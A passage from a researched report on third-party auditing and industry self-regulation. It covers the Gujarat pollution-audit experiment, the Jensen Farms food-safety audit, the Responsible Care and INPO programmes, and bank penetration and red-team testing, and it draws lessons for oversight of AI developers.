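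Watching teams use the checklist lets a hospital discover that they are skipping half the items, though it may not save lives directly. Ontario instead published the count each hospital reported, which was usually based on a nurse's judgement of whether the team had completed the checklist. Hospitals therefore had a reason to report high figures, and the province had no way to check them.

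## Pollution audits in Gujarat and the question of who pays the auditor

An outside auditor could check self-reported figures like those of Ontario's hospitals, but the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Audits of financial accounts, food safety and environmental certificates generally work this way, and Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, knew of no audit market that worked differently. They ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when plants no longer control who audits them or how much the auditor earns.

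### How honest auditors lose business

Gujarat has required outside pollution audits since 1996. Farmers had sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, and the High Court ordered the most polluting kinds of plant to have a yearly audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, takes samples of wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

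The court expected some cheating, so it required audit teams to have four members with scientific or engineering degrees, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and let the regulator disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But the plant still hired and paid the auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's work.

A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, then roughly $800. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, and plants that disclosed their payments reported an average of 24,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples. An honest auditor had to charge more, so even a clean plant could save money by hiring a less careful one. A plant that broke the limits could also avoid the risk of a bad report. An auditor known to be lenient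 could expect the same clients back the next year.

Everyone involved knew that the system was failing. The regulator barely reviewed the reports because it didn't believe them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished because the regulator did nothing with them, but lost. The hollow structures that Meyer and Rowan described give an organisation legitimacy, but Gujarat's audits had lost even that and continued only because a court had ordered them.

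### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
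2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely the original readings matched the repeat ones. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

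Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution in both groups. The researchers could therefore compare the auditors' figures with independent ones and find out whether the plants had become cleaner.

### Readings just below the limit

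The false reporting was clearest in the figures for particulate matter, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler chimney. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

| Particulate readings at plants under the old rules | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75% to 100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |
| Further below | 20% | 22% |

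The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the repeat measurements did not. A cluster alone doesn't prove fraud, because plants save money by cleaning up only as much as the law demands, and a friendly government might set the limit where most plants already pass. Either of these would have produced the same cluster in the repeat measurements. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. An auditor who wanted to avoid the cost of sampling could apparently write down a figure slightly under the limit for almost any plant, so that it passed without looking suspiciously good.

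Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings wrongly put the plant within the limit. Plants may have caused some of this, because they knew the audit date and could run their cleaning equipment that day, whereas the repeat visits were a surprise. But plants under the new rules also knew the date, so this can't explain why their auditors reported so differently.

### Effects on reports and on pollution

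The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under these rules, 39% of particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 73% under the old rules. Only 14% of the repeat measurements were in that range, so some auditors were still adjusting their figures.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Over the two years, firms that did so were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules than under the old ones. The improvement therefore didn't come from more honest firms taking the better-paid work.

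The plants then polluted less. In the final survey, their readings averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of plants under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also accounted for much of the average difference, which shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. The researchers thought the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had a record of violations.

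The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. It was 57% under the old rules and less than 3 percentage points higher under the new ones, a difference that could be chance. The dirtiest plants had cleaned up, while those slightly over the limit mostly had not. More accurate audits probably changed behaviour only where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant at less than 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

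Duflo and colleagues estimated the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, though they called these figures "far from definitive".

### Which change made the difference

The experiment tested the new rules as a package because there were too few plants to try each change separately. It can't show how much random assignment, the pooled fee and the repeat visits each contributed to the improvement.

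There is weaker evidence about two of the changes. When pay for accuracy began at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The timing is consistent with an effect of the new pay, though something else could have changed at the same time. The colleges' surprise visits to plants under the old rules also seem to have had an effect. Audit firms that had recently had a reading checked reported more accurately at those plants, presumably because they realised someone might check their work there too.

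Extra income alone doesn't explain the results. An audit firm working under both sets of rules could spend the higher fees on any of its audits, but it reported more truthfully only where the new rules applied.

Duflo and colleagues relied on economic reasoning for the rest. If the fee rises but nobody checks the work, the auditor can pocket the money or share it with the plant. If someone checks the work but the plant still chooses the auditor, auditors known for leniency continue to attract clients. An auditor assigned at random will still skip the sampling if the fee doesn't cover it. On this reasoning, a regulator that adopts half the package may get much less than half the benefit.

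### What the regulator kept

The regulator's leaders approved random assignment, repeat checks and fixed fees for auditors in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission, which took until 2015. Software then began to match auditors with plants at random across the state, so neither auditors nor the regulator's staff could influence the choice. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the experimenters' own research network, states that the tested reforms were expanded across Gujarat.

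3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from an organisation that helped fund the experiment, found that one of the reforms was missing. Officials still only checked the audit reports and had not hired anyone to return to the plants and repeat the measurements. A former official said that the regulator had adopted the few suggestions that were "practicable" and kept the rest for later. 3ie thought that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, might be the reason.

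The regulator thus kept the changes it could make with software and a fee schedule, and left out the one that required people to visit factories every year. Without those visits, a randomly assigned auditor can still invent readings or take a bribe for good ones. Adopters often lose the substance of a practice because they don't know what each part is for, but this regulator probably did know, since it had helped design the experiment.

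The closest thing to a later test of the scheme is *Other important issues*, a chapter of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat. India's national auditor examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Only six gave the total amount of pollution the plant released into the air, and five of those calculated it incorrectly. Readings in the audit reports did not match those from the regulator's inspections or from automatic monitors. The national auditor concluded that the scheme's purpose "is defeated", partly because the public could not see the reports.

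The state government replied that its limits applied to the concentration of pollutants, not the total amount. That is a fair answer to the first complaint, but it doesn't explain the mismatched readings. The chapter doesn't give the size or direction of the mismatches, and it has no comparison group. Its 26 sites also included power stations and refineries, whereas the experiment covered small and medium-sized plants. The chapter therefore can't show whether random assignment and set fees preserved any of the original improvement. It does support 3ie's suspicion about staff, since the state had abolished 223 of the regulator's posts in 2018 even though the regulator's workload had grown several times over.

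Other states were slow to follow. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the scheme but changed nothing, and in 2019 their plants were still certifying their own compliance. The national Environment Audit Rules, from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), require random assignment but also mention audits that a project's own operator assigns, so it is unclear how widely the requirement applies.

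| Feature | Experiment, 2009–10 | Gujarat since 2015 | National rules, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random | Random, by software | Random, with a possible exception |
| Fee | 45,000 rupees from a central pool | Set fee, which the plant pays | Left to government guidelines |
| Repeat measurements | 20% of readings | None on site as of 2019 | Not among the listed duties of the agency that supervises auditors |
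| Pay for accuracy | In the second year | Not among the approved changes | Left to government guidelines |

Experts told Mongabay-India that the scheme's integrity would depend on the auditors' independence (*External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities*, 2025). Random assignment helps, but the auditors' fee is the other source of financial conflict, and the rules leave officials to settle it later.

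### A "superior" rating for Jensen Farms

In July 2011 a private auditor gave the cantaloupe packing plant at Jensen Farms, in Colorado, a "superior" rating of 96 out of 100. Within weeks, investigators linked the farm's melons to an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection. According to Meat+Poultry's *Third party food safety audits under scrutiny*, the outbreak made 146 people ill in 28 states and killed 30 of them. The trade magazine Food Engineering reported that the farm had hired the auditing company, Primus Labs, at its distributor's request, and that Primus had passed the job to a subcontractor.

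A US House committee found that the auditor had graded the plant only against basic industry standards, not the government's safety guidance for fresh produce. CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012) adds that the owners had bought used equipment partly on the private auditor's advice. The Food and Drug Administration later named that equipment as a probable factor in the outbreak.

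Nothing here proves that the auditor raised the score to please a client. The auditor may have honestly applied a standard that was too weak to serve its purpose. But a farm that pays for its own audit has little reason to ask for a tougher standard than its buyers insist on. A representative of one of the auditing companies told the committee that audits were not meant to help clients improve food safety, according to an Associated Press report in Salon, *Food Facility Audits Largely Ignore FDA Guidance* (2012). Retailers often relied on such audits to make sure the food they bought was safe.

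### Can anything else keep a paid auditor honest?

Defenders of the ordinary arrangement argue that an auditor's reputation is worth more to it than any one client, because nobody will pay for its certificates if buyers or regulators stop trusting it. Duflo and colleagues accept that concern for reputation can work better as a safeguard where a few large firms dominate the market. They also found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged more in Gujarat.

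But reputation was not enough in Gujarat, and it has also failed in markets with better-known firms. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

Gujarat also had official oversight. The regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, but it rarely had the evidence until someone repeated the measurements. Legal liability has a similar weakness, because victims can sue an auditor only if they can trace the harm to a particular site. This is easier with contaminated melons than with pollution in a river that hundreds of factories share.

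The best evidence that audit results depend on more than who pays comes from inspections of factories that supply global brands. In *Monitoring global supply chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of whether suppliers followed codes of conduct. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when an individual auditor had visited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when all its members were men. A buyer could therefore get stricter audits by paying for them and by choosing and training the teams better.

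This wasn't an experiment, so suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest in other ways. The count of violations also doesn't show how many the auditors missed, because nobody repeated the inspections as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. On whether such monitoring helps workers, *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) identified several conditions under which codes and inspections were more likely to accompany real improvements in factories.

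Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to understand a client, as with a large company's accounts. The same would presumably apply to AI developers, whoever paid their auditors. But in the supplier audits, inspectors who had visited a factory before reported fewer violations there, so longer assignments may make auditors less strict as well as more expert.

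## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear industries

Companies in the nuclear and chemical industries set up their own safety programmes after disasters, whereas a court forced Gujarat's factories to accept audits. American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Chemical companies launched Responsible Care after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In both industries, executives feared that the public would blame every company for the worst one's failures. INPO became a model that other industries hoped to copy. Responsible Care spread much further, but researchers who measured its effect on pollution found no benefit.

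### What Responsible Care asked of its members

By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme, and other sectors had modelled programmes on it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, introduced the programme in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

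The American programme had ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices between them. The codes described what companies should do but not what they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) points out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

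Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. A member of the association's board described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

### Did members pollute less?

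King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories above a certain size have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, whether or not they belong to any programme. The data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of those companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and these members owned about a third of the plants.

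The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. This let them compare a large paint factory with other paint factories of the same size.

On this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. The gap was small, about 0.045 standard deviations a year. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, though few companies had done either. They were therefore more confident that Responsible Care had failed to help than that it had done harm.

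The pattern was similar for total emissions. Adjusted for size and other differences, non-members' annual reductions grew by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' grew by less than 2. This may be because the programme drew campaigners' and regulators' attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

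The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so both its critics and its defenders could cite real figures. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still publishes similar figures. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without the same figure for non-members, readers cannot tell whether the programme contributed to the fall.

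### Why poor performers join

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two ways a self-regulation programme can go wrong. One is moral hazard, where companies join and then make less effort because membership protects them from criticism. The other is adverse selection, where the companies with the most to hide are the ones that most want to join.

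Suppose five companies with pollution scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 belong to a programme, and outsiders judge every member by the average, 60. The two cleanest companies would look better if they left and published their own records. If they left, the average would rise to 80, and the company with a score of 60 would have a reason to leave too. Eventually only the dirtiest company would remain. A programme can stop this by refusing or expelling poor performers, but Responsible Care did neither.

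King and Lenox found only part of this pattern. Members in 1990 were dirtier than similar non-members, but all of them had to adopt the programme to stay in the trade association, so many had probably joined it for other reasons. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence, and they were also dirtier than those that stayed out. However, the clean companies did not leave. Large companies and those with well-known names were more likely to belong, presumably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

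Selection makes the programme's own effect harder to measure, because the kind of company that joins might have improved slowly anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. When a company joins, all its plants become members, so a plant may become a member because of conditions at the company's other plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used these outside influences to separate the effect of membership from the type of company. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

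The same researchers reached a much more favourable conclusion about safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years and found that members had considerably fewer accidents than they would have had outside the programme. An explosion damages a company's own plant and makes the news, while slightly higher emissions do it little harm. Responsible Care may have worked where members already had strong reasons of their own to improve. It is therefore too harsh to call the programme empty, even though it did not reduce pollution.

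### Compulsory certification

The association agreed to the outside checks that critics had asked for. It replaced the old codes with a standard management system and required third-party certification from 2005. King and Lenox's research played a direct role in improving the programme, according to a federal report cited in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

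Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' emissions with those of other plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no discernible effect of certification on average. The study could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

The most likely reason is that the certifier examines a company's management system, as in the audits Michael Power described, while the auditors in Gujarat examined emissions.

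### How INPO works

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island concluded that meeting government rules did not guarantee safety, and told the nuclear industry to set and police higher standards of its own. The industry also hoped to avoid stricter regulation. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gives the fullest account of what followed. The title refers to how nuclear executives saw their position after 1979: a serious accident at any plant could end the business for all of them.

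The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* in May 2026. It includes a chapter that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) wrote about itself. Every company licensed to run a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to INPO. Four features give INPO influence.

1. **Visits by peers.** About every two years, a team inspects each plant. A full review has usually involved 18 to 25 experts, some of them from other companies' plants. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies and judge the plant against standards that often exceed the law. About a third of INPO's technical staff are on loan, mostly from member companies, typically for 18 to 24 months.
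2. **Ratings in front of other executives.** INPO gives each plant a score from 1, the best, to 5. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at the annual conference where chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst. Rees called this "management by embarrassment".
3. **Insurance.** The companies own a collective insurer, which receives INPO's reports. A poor result can raise a company's premiums.
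4. **The regulator.** The NRC has full-time inspectors at every plant and can shut one down. If INPO finds a breach of federal rules and the company doesn't report it, INPO must make sure that the NRC finds out.

INPO can also take a problem to a company's board or suspend its membership. According to a summary by StoneTurn, a consultancy that reviewed the nuclear industry's worker safety in 2011, Rees's book also found that INPO's board, which consists largely of industry executives, rarely overruled the staff, and that INPO raised its standards as plants improved. Raising standards in this way makes a programme less likely to become a formality that everyone passes.

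### Peach Bottom

The case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how these pressures worked when a company resisted them. An executive of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, enclosed INPO's history of the case in a letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant the lowest rating. INPO's president wrote to the chief executive and met him privately, but found the company's managers defensive. In late 1986 the rating rose by one grade.

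The company had meanwhile hired six engineers from General Electric to make its operators more professional. The engineers complained to management and, when that had no effect, went to the NRC. The NRC closed the plant on March 31, 1987, after reports that operators were sleeping on duty. In the company's interviews, witnesses described rubber-band fights in the control room and a time when everyone there was asleep.

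INPO gave the plant the lowest rating again that September, after the shutdown. In January 1988 INPO's president wrote to a committee of the company's board, blamed senior management for the plant's culture, and asked the company to show the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. According to StoneTurn, Rees describes in detail how INPO got the managers replaced.

INPO's inspectors did well to diagnose the problem more than two years before the shutdown, but embarrassment and private warnings did not make the company fix it. It took outsiders' complaints and a government order to shut down the unsafe plant at Peach Bottom. This is evidence against the argument by Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO's effectiveness, that the NRC could disappear without harming plant operations.

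### How much credit does INPO deserve?

American nuclear plants run far more reliably than they did in 1979. In its chapter for the NRC, INPO reports that the typical plant is now available to produce more than 93% of its maximum output, and that radiation doses and workplace accidents are near record lows. But emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024, and INPO admits it is struggling to meet its goal of halving serious equipment and operating failures from the 2021 level.

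Nobody can say how much of the long-term improvement INPO caused. All the operators joined, so INPO, unlike Responsible Care, has no non-members to compare with its members. Other things also changed after Three Mile Island. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a trade group's report on the previous two decades, credits the companies' own safety culture and a strong NRC as well as INPO. Devanney attributes much of the higher output in the 1980s to growing demand for electricity, since the country had built more power stations than it needed.

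Reliability is also an imperfect measure of safety. Meltdowns are so rare that decades without one prove little about any particular programme. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found serious corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel. Later reviews concluded that the plant and the NRC could have prevented this near-disaster by following established procedures. INPO had been inspecting plants for over 20 years by 2002, but it started special visits to check for such corrosion only afterwards.

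The best evidence that INPO improved safety is therefore Rees's detailed record of how it pressured companies, not the industry's performance figures. That record makes an improvement plausible, but it can't show how large it was.

### The case against secrecy

INPO keeps its reports and ratings from the public. It argues that plant staff will speak frankly only if they know inspectors will use the information privately and constructively. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader spent nine years in court seeking access to INPO's reports and lost in 1993. Rees could write his book only because one operator, the Tennessee Valley Authority, is a federal agency and had to release documents.

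Some of the strongest calls for openness came from the industry's own advisers. In 1985 a review commissioned by the electricity companies recommended naming both the excellent plants and those that needed special attention. The industry rejected only this recommendation. In 1992 the National Research Council also called for publicly identifying chronic poor performers and threatening to cancel their insurance.

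StoneTurn questions why the public can't see reports that the NRC's staff can. It suggests that the companies publish the findings themselves, and believes INPO will never use its full power otherwise. INPO's concern about frankness is reasonable, since an operator may not admit a mistake that could end up in a newspaper. But that is a weaker reason to hide a plant's overall score, which doesn't reveal what any individual said. Secrecy also prevents people living near a plant like Peach Bottom from learning that it has the lowest rating until something else exposes the problem.

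### Why the two programmes differed

| Feature | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 companies, with most of the industry's firms outside | Every American nuclear operator |
| Standard | Management practices, with targets chosen by each company | Shared standards for how well a plant performs |
| Checking | Self-assessment | Inspection by INPO staff and peers |
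| Who sees the result | The trade association | The company, the insurer and, for rankings, other chief executives |
| Penalties | Expulsion possible but never used | Higher insurance costs, pressure on managers, suspension |
| Regulator's role | None in the programme | Can inspect and close plants |

Both industries feared sharing the blame for an accident, so that fear alone doesn't explain the difference. After Bhopal, people who lived more than a few miles from a chemical plant did not distinguish between chemical companies. But King and Lenox note that Responsible Care mainly protected a shared reputation, which a trade association can defend through public relations without reducing pollution. Nuclear operators also needed the government's permission to keep running.

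The number of companies matters partly because it affects whether any can stay outside the self-regulatory body. INPO's 22 members make up the whole industry, so a company can't refuse to join to avoid inspection, or leave to escape the reputation of poor performers. Chief executives in such a small group also know one another, which makes a bad ranking more embarrassing.

Expert inspection seems necessary, but its effect depends on what the inspectors examine. Responsible Care brought in outside certifiers without any visible effect on emissions. INPO's teams include people who run reactors and can recognise a badly run control room. Their inspections also help plants earn more, because a plant with fewer breakdowns sells more electricity. Chemical companies often earn nothing extra by cutting emissions.

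King and Lenox considered sanctions the most important difference between the two programmes, and proposed that "informed outsiders" should impose them. The Peach Bottom case supports this, at least for companies that ignore criticism. But the programmes differ in so many ways that comparing them can't establish which feature mattered most. The surgical checklist studies couldn't establish that either.

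The oil industry considered copying INPO after the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010. The commission that investigated the spill saw that oil companies, like nuclear operators, shared an interest in preventing accidents, but it also saw obstacles to copying the model. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, nuclear power then involved only 26 companies at 66 sites, which made self-policing much easier to organise. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted any new body to work alongside strong federal regulation.

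### How far the comparison extends to AI developers

The leading AI developers are few enough to form a group like INPO, and a disaster at one of them could bring strict regulation of them all. But their current safety frameworks are more like Responsible Care, because each company chooses its own thresholds and no industry body enforces them.

Competition is a serious obstacle to closer cooperation. When INPO began, government regulation limited competition between electricity companies, so an engineer who inspected another company's plant would learn little that could help win customers. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers and guard their methods closely. Letting a rival's researchers examine an unreleased model would be a much larger commercial risk for them. Antitrust law could also restrict any penalties they agreed on.

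INPO's inspectors could also draw on years of experience with reactors. AI evaluators still disagree about which test scores indicate danger, so experts from rival companies might agree on a rating without knowing whether it measured safety. And no American regulator has permanent inspectors at AI companies who could act if private criticism failed, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom.

Outsiders would also find an AI programme harder to evaluate than Responsible Care, because AI companies publish no record comparable to the emissions reports that King and Lenox used. Those reports covered ten years and were collected from both members and non-members under the same legal rules. King and Lenox warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

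## Security testing of banks

Companies have long hired outside experts to break into their computer systems and report how they did it. This service, called penetration testing, became a routine yearly purchase for businesses that handle payment cards, and critics complained that the cheapest version was enough to comply. From 2014, financial regulators in Britain and then the European Union developed a much more demanding test for their most important banks. The EU has since made its version compulsory, so it could become routine too.

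### Two kinds of test

A penetration test looks for technical weaknesses, often in a single system. Testers might examine a bank's website and list the faults that could let an intruder in. In a red-team exercise, testers imitate a particular kind of attacker with a specific goal, such as taking control of the bank's payments, and they may try to deceive staff as well as break into computers. The bank's defenders don't know about the exercise, so it also tests them, which most AI red teaming doesn't do.

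The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets the detailed rules for the EU's compulsory tests, draws the same distinction. It describes ordinary penetration tests as useful, but notes that they don't assess how a whole organisation would withstand a targeted attack.

### How penetration testing became routine

Companies that accept cards from the major brands have to follow the security standard of an industry council founded in 2006. Fortune (2015) reported that the standard required at least one penetration test a year and quarterly vulnerability scans, in which software checks a system for known faults. Many aspects of card security were improving at the time, and regular testing was the only category that had declined over the previous year.

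Critics were more concerned about the tests that companies did buy. Netragard, a testing firm, complained that the standard didn't define how serious a threat the testers had to simulate, so a company could comply by buying the most basic service. Netragard would gain from stricter rules, but academic researchers also found problems. Knowles, Baron and McGarr concluded in *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* that market failures had left clients with "ambiguous and inconsistent services". They found that these failures occurred at the beginning and end of a job, so standardising the testing methods would not fix them.

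Testing firms told researchers that competitors were selling vulnerability assessments "badged as penetration tests", according to Lancaster University's *Ethical hacking industry needs greater professional standards*. A customer who wanted a thorough test could easily buy the wrong service, and one who only needed to satisfy the card rules had little reason to object.

This is fairly weak evidence of decline. Much of it comes from testing firms, which lose business to cheaper rivals, and it doesn't show what companies bought before the card rules. Many shops had probably never paid for a test, so even a basic one may have been an improvement.

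The card industry has also addressed some of the complaints. Security Arsenal's *PCI DSS penetration testing requirements (Requirement 11.4)*, a vendor's guide to the current standard, explains that a scan doesn't count as a penetration test. Companies must also fix the exploitable weaknesses that testers find and repeat the test to confirm the fixes. But companies often schedule the yearly test and then make a major change to their systems a few months later. Ziegler, Sosa and Johnson's *Beyond the Checkbox*, a presentation published by the card council, called compliance "a snapshot" and recommended adding red-team exercises.

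### From CBEST to a European law

The Bank of England and Britain's other financial regulators started CBEST, their programme of red-team tests, in 2014. It covers firms whose failure could damage the wider financial system. Specialists first work out who might attack each firm and how. Testers then imitate those attackers against the firm's live systems.

The Dutch central bank learned from CBEST when it set up its own programme, TIBER (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), in 2016. Hielkema and Kleijmeer (2019) write in *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing* that British supervisors ran CBEST and expected firms to comply, while the Dutch made participation voluntary and kept the tests separate from supervision. The Dutch feared that banks would avoid daring tests if a bad finding could bring immediate action from the supervisor.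 Supervisors therefore received a summary and the repair plan, and had to visit the bank to see more detailed results.

The central bank went through a test itself during the pilot round, and by 2019 every Dutch institution classed as critical to the financial system had also been tested. Hielkema and Kleijmeer credit this to trust, though both worked for the central bank and were describing their own programme. Among other improvements that followed from the pilot, the central team began to supply general information about threats, so each bank no longer had to pay for its own.

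The European Central Bank (ECB) and national central banks published a common version, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act then required selected financial institutions to undergo such tests at least every three years. The ECB updated TIBER-EU in February 2025 to match the new law, and banks can use it as a handbook for the required test.

### The compulsory test, step by step

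| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The bank chooses which critical functions to test and hires the specialists | Scope due within 6 months of the official notice |
| Threat intelligence | An outside firm studies likely attackers and proposes scenarios | Usually about 4 weeks |
| Attack | Testers carry out at least three scenarios on live systems | At least 12 weeks |
| Review | Testers and defenders write reports and replay the attack together | Within 10 weeks of the attack's end |
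| Repair plan | The bank explains the causes of each weakness and how it will fix them | Within 8 weeks of officials accepting the reports |
| Attestation | Officials certify that the bank carried out the test properly | After they approve the summary and repair plan |

If a bank used all the time allowed for preparation and review, and the test attack lasted the minimum 12 weeks, the bank would need about 60 weeks to reach a repair plan. Official reviews would add to that.

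Several of these steps make it harder for a bank to choose an easy test. When selecting which functions to test, the bank must consider their importance to the financial system as well as to its own business. Its board and the authority must both approve the choice. The threat intelligence must be specific to that bank, and no more than one scenario can be speculative. The people who gather the intelligence work separately from the testers, who might otherwise favour methods they already know.

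Only a small "control team" inside the bank knows about the test, and where possible its members refer to the test by a code name. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them information or access. Without this help, the testers could spend all 12 weeks trying to get past strong outer defences, and the bank would learn nothing about how it would deal with an intruder who had already got in.

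The defenders learn about the exercise only when the attack is over. They then review the attack with the testers, comparing what the testers did with what the defenders noticed. In the repair plan, the bank must name the staff responsible for each improvement, give an expected completion date and state the risk of not fixing the weakness. Unlike the card rules, the EU's requirements for the plan don't include a repeat test.

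### Qualified testers and an official observer

The Act calls for testers "of the highest suitability and reputability", as quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Digital operational resilience testing*. A bank could interpret that almost any way it liked, but the European Commission added specific minimums. An outside testing team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. The largest banks must use outside testers. Other institutions may use their own staff if the authority agrees, but must hire outsiders for every third test.

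An official called a test manager follows each test from beginning to end. The manager checks the choice of testers before the bank signs a contract, reviews the attack plan and receives progress reports at least weekly. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) lets the manager invalidate a test if, for example, someone compromises its secrecy or the bank doesn't conduct it "in the right spirit". The bank can continue the test for its own benefit, but it won't receive an attestation.

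This supervision matters because the bank still chooses and pays the testers, as Gujarat's factories once chose and paid their pollution auditors. The official can block an unqualified firm and see whether the testers are doing the work. But the regulation doesn't provide for the repeat checks used in the Gujarat experiment. A bank could still prefer a qualified firm that tends to find little to fix.

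A bank can pass the test no matter what weaknesses the testers find. *TIBER-DE*, the guide to the testing programme run by Germany's central bank, the Deutsche Bundesbank, says a test is "deemed successful if it has been performed correctly". This gives banks less reason to hide weaknesses or look for lenient testers. But a bank with poor defences can receive the same attestation as one with excellent defences, because the attestation is evidence only that the bank took a serious test and planned repairs.

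### What the tests find

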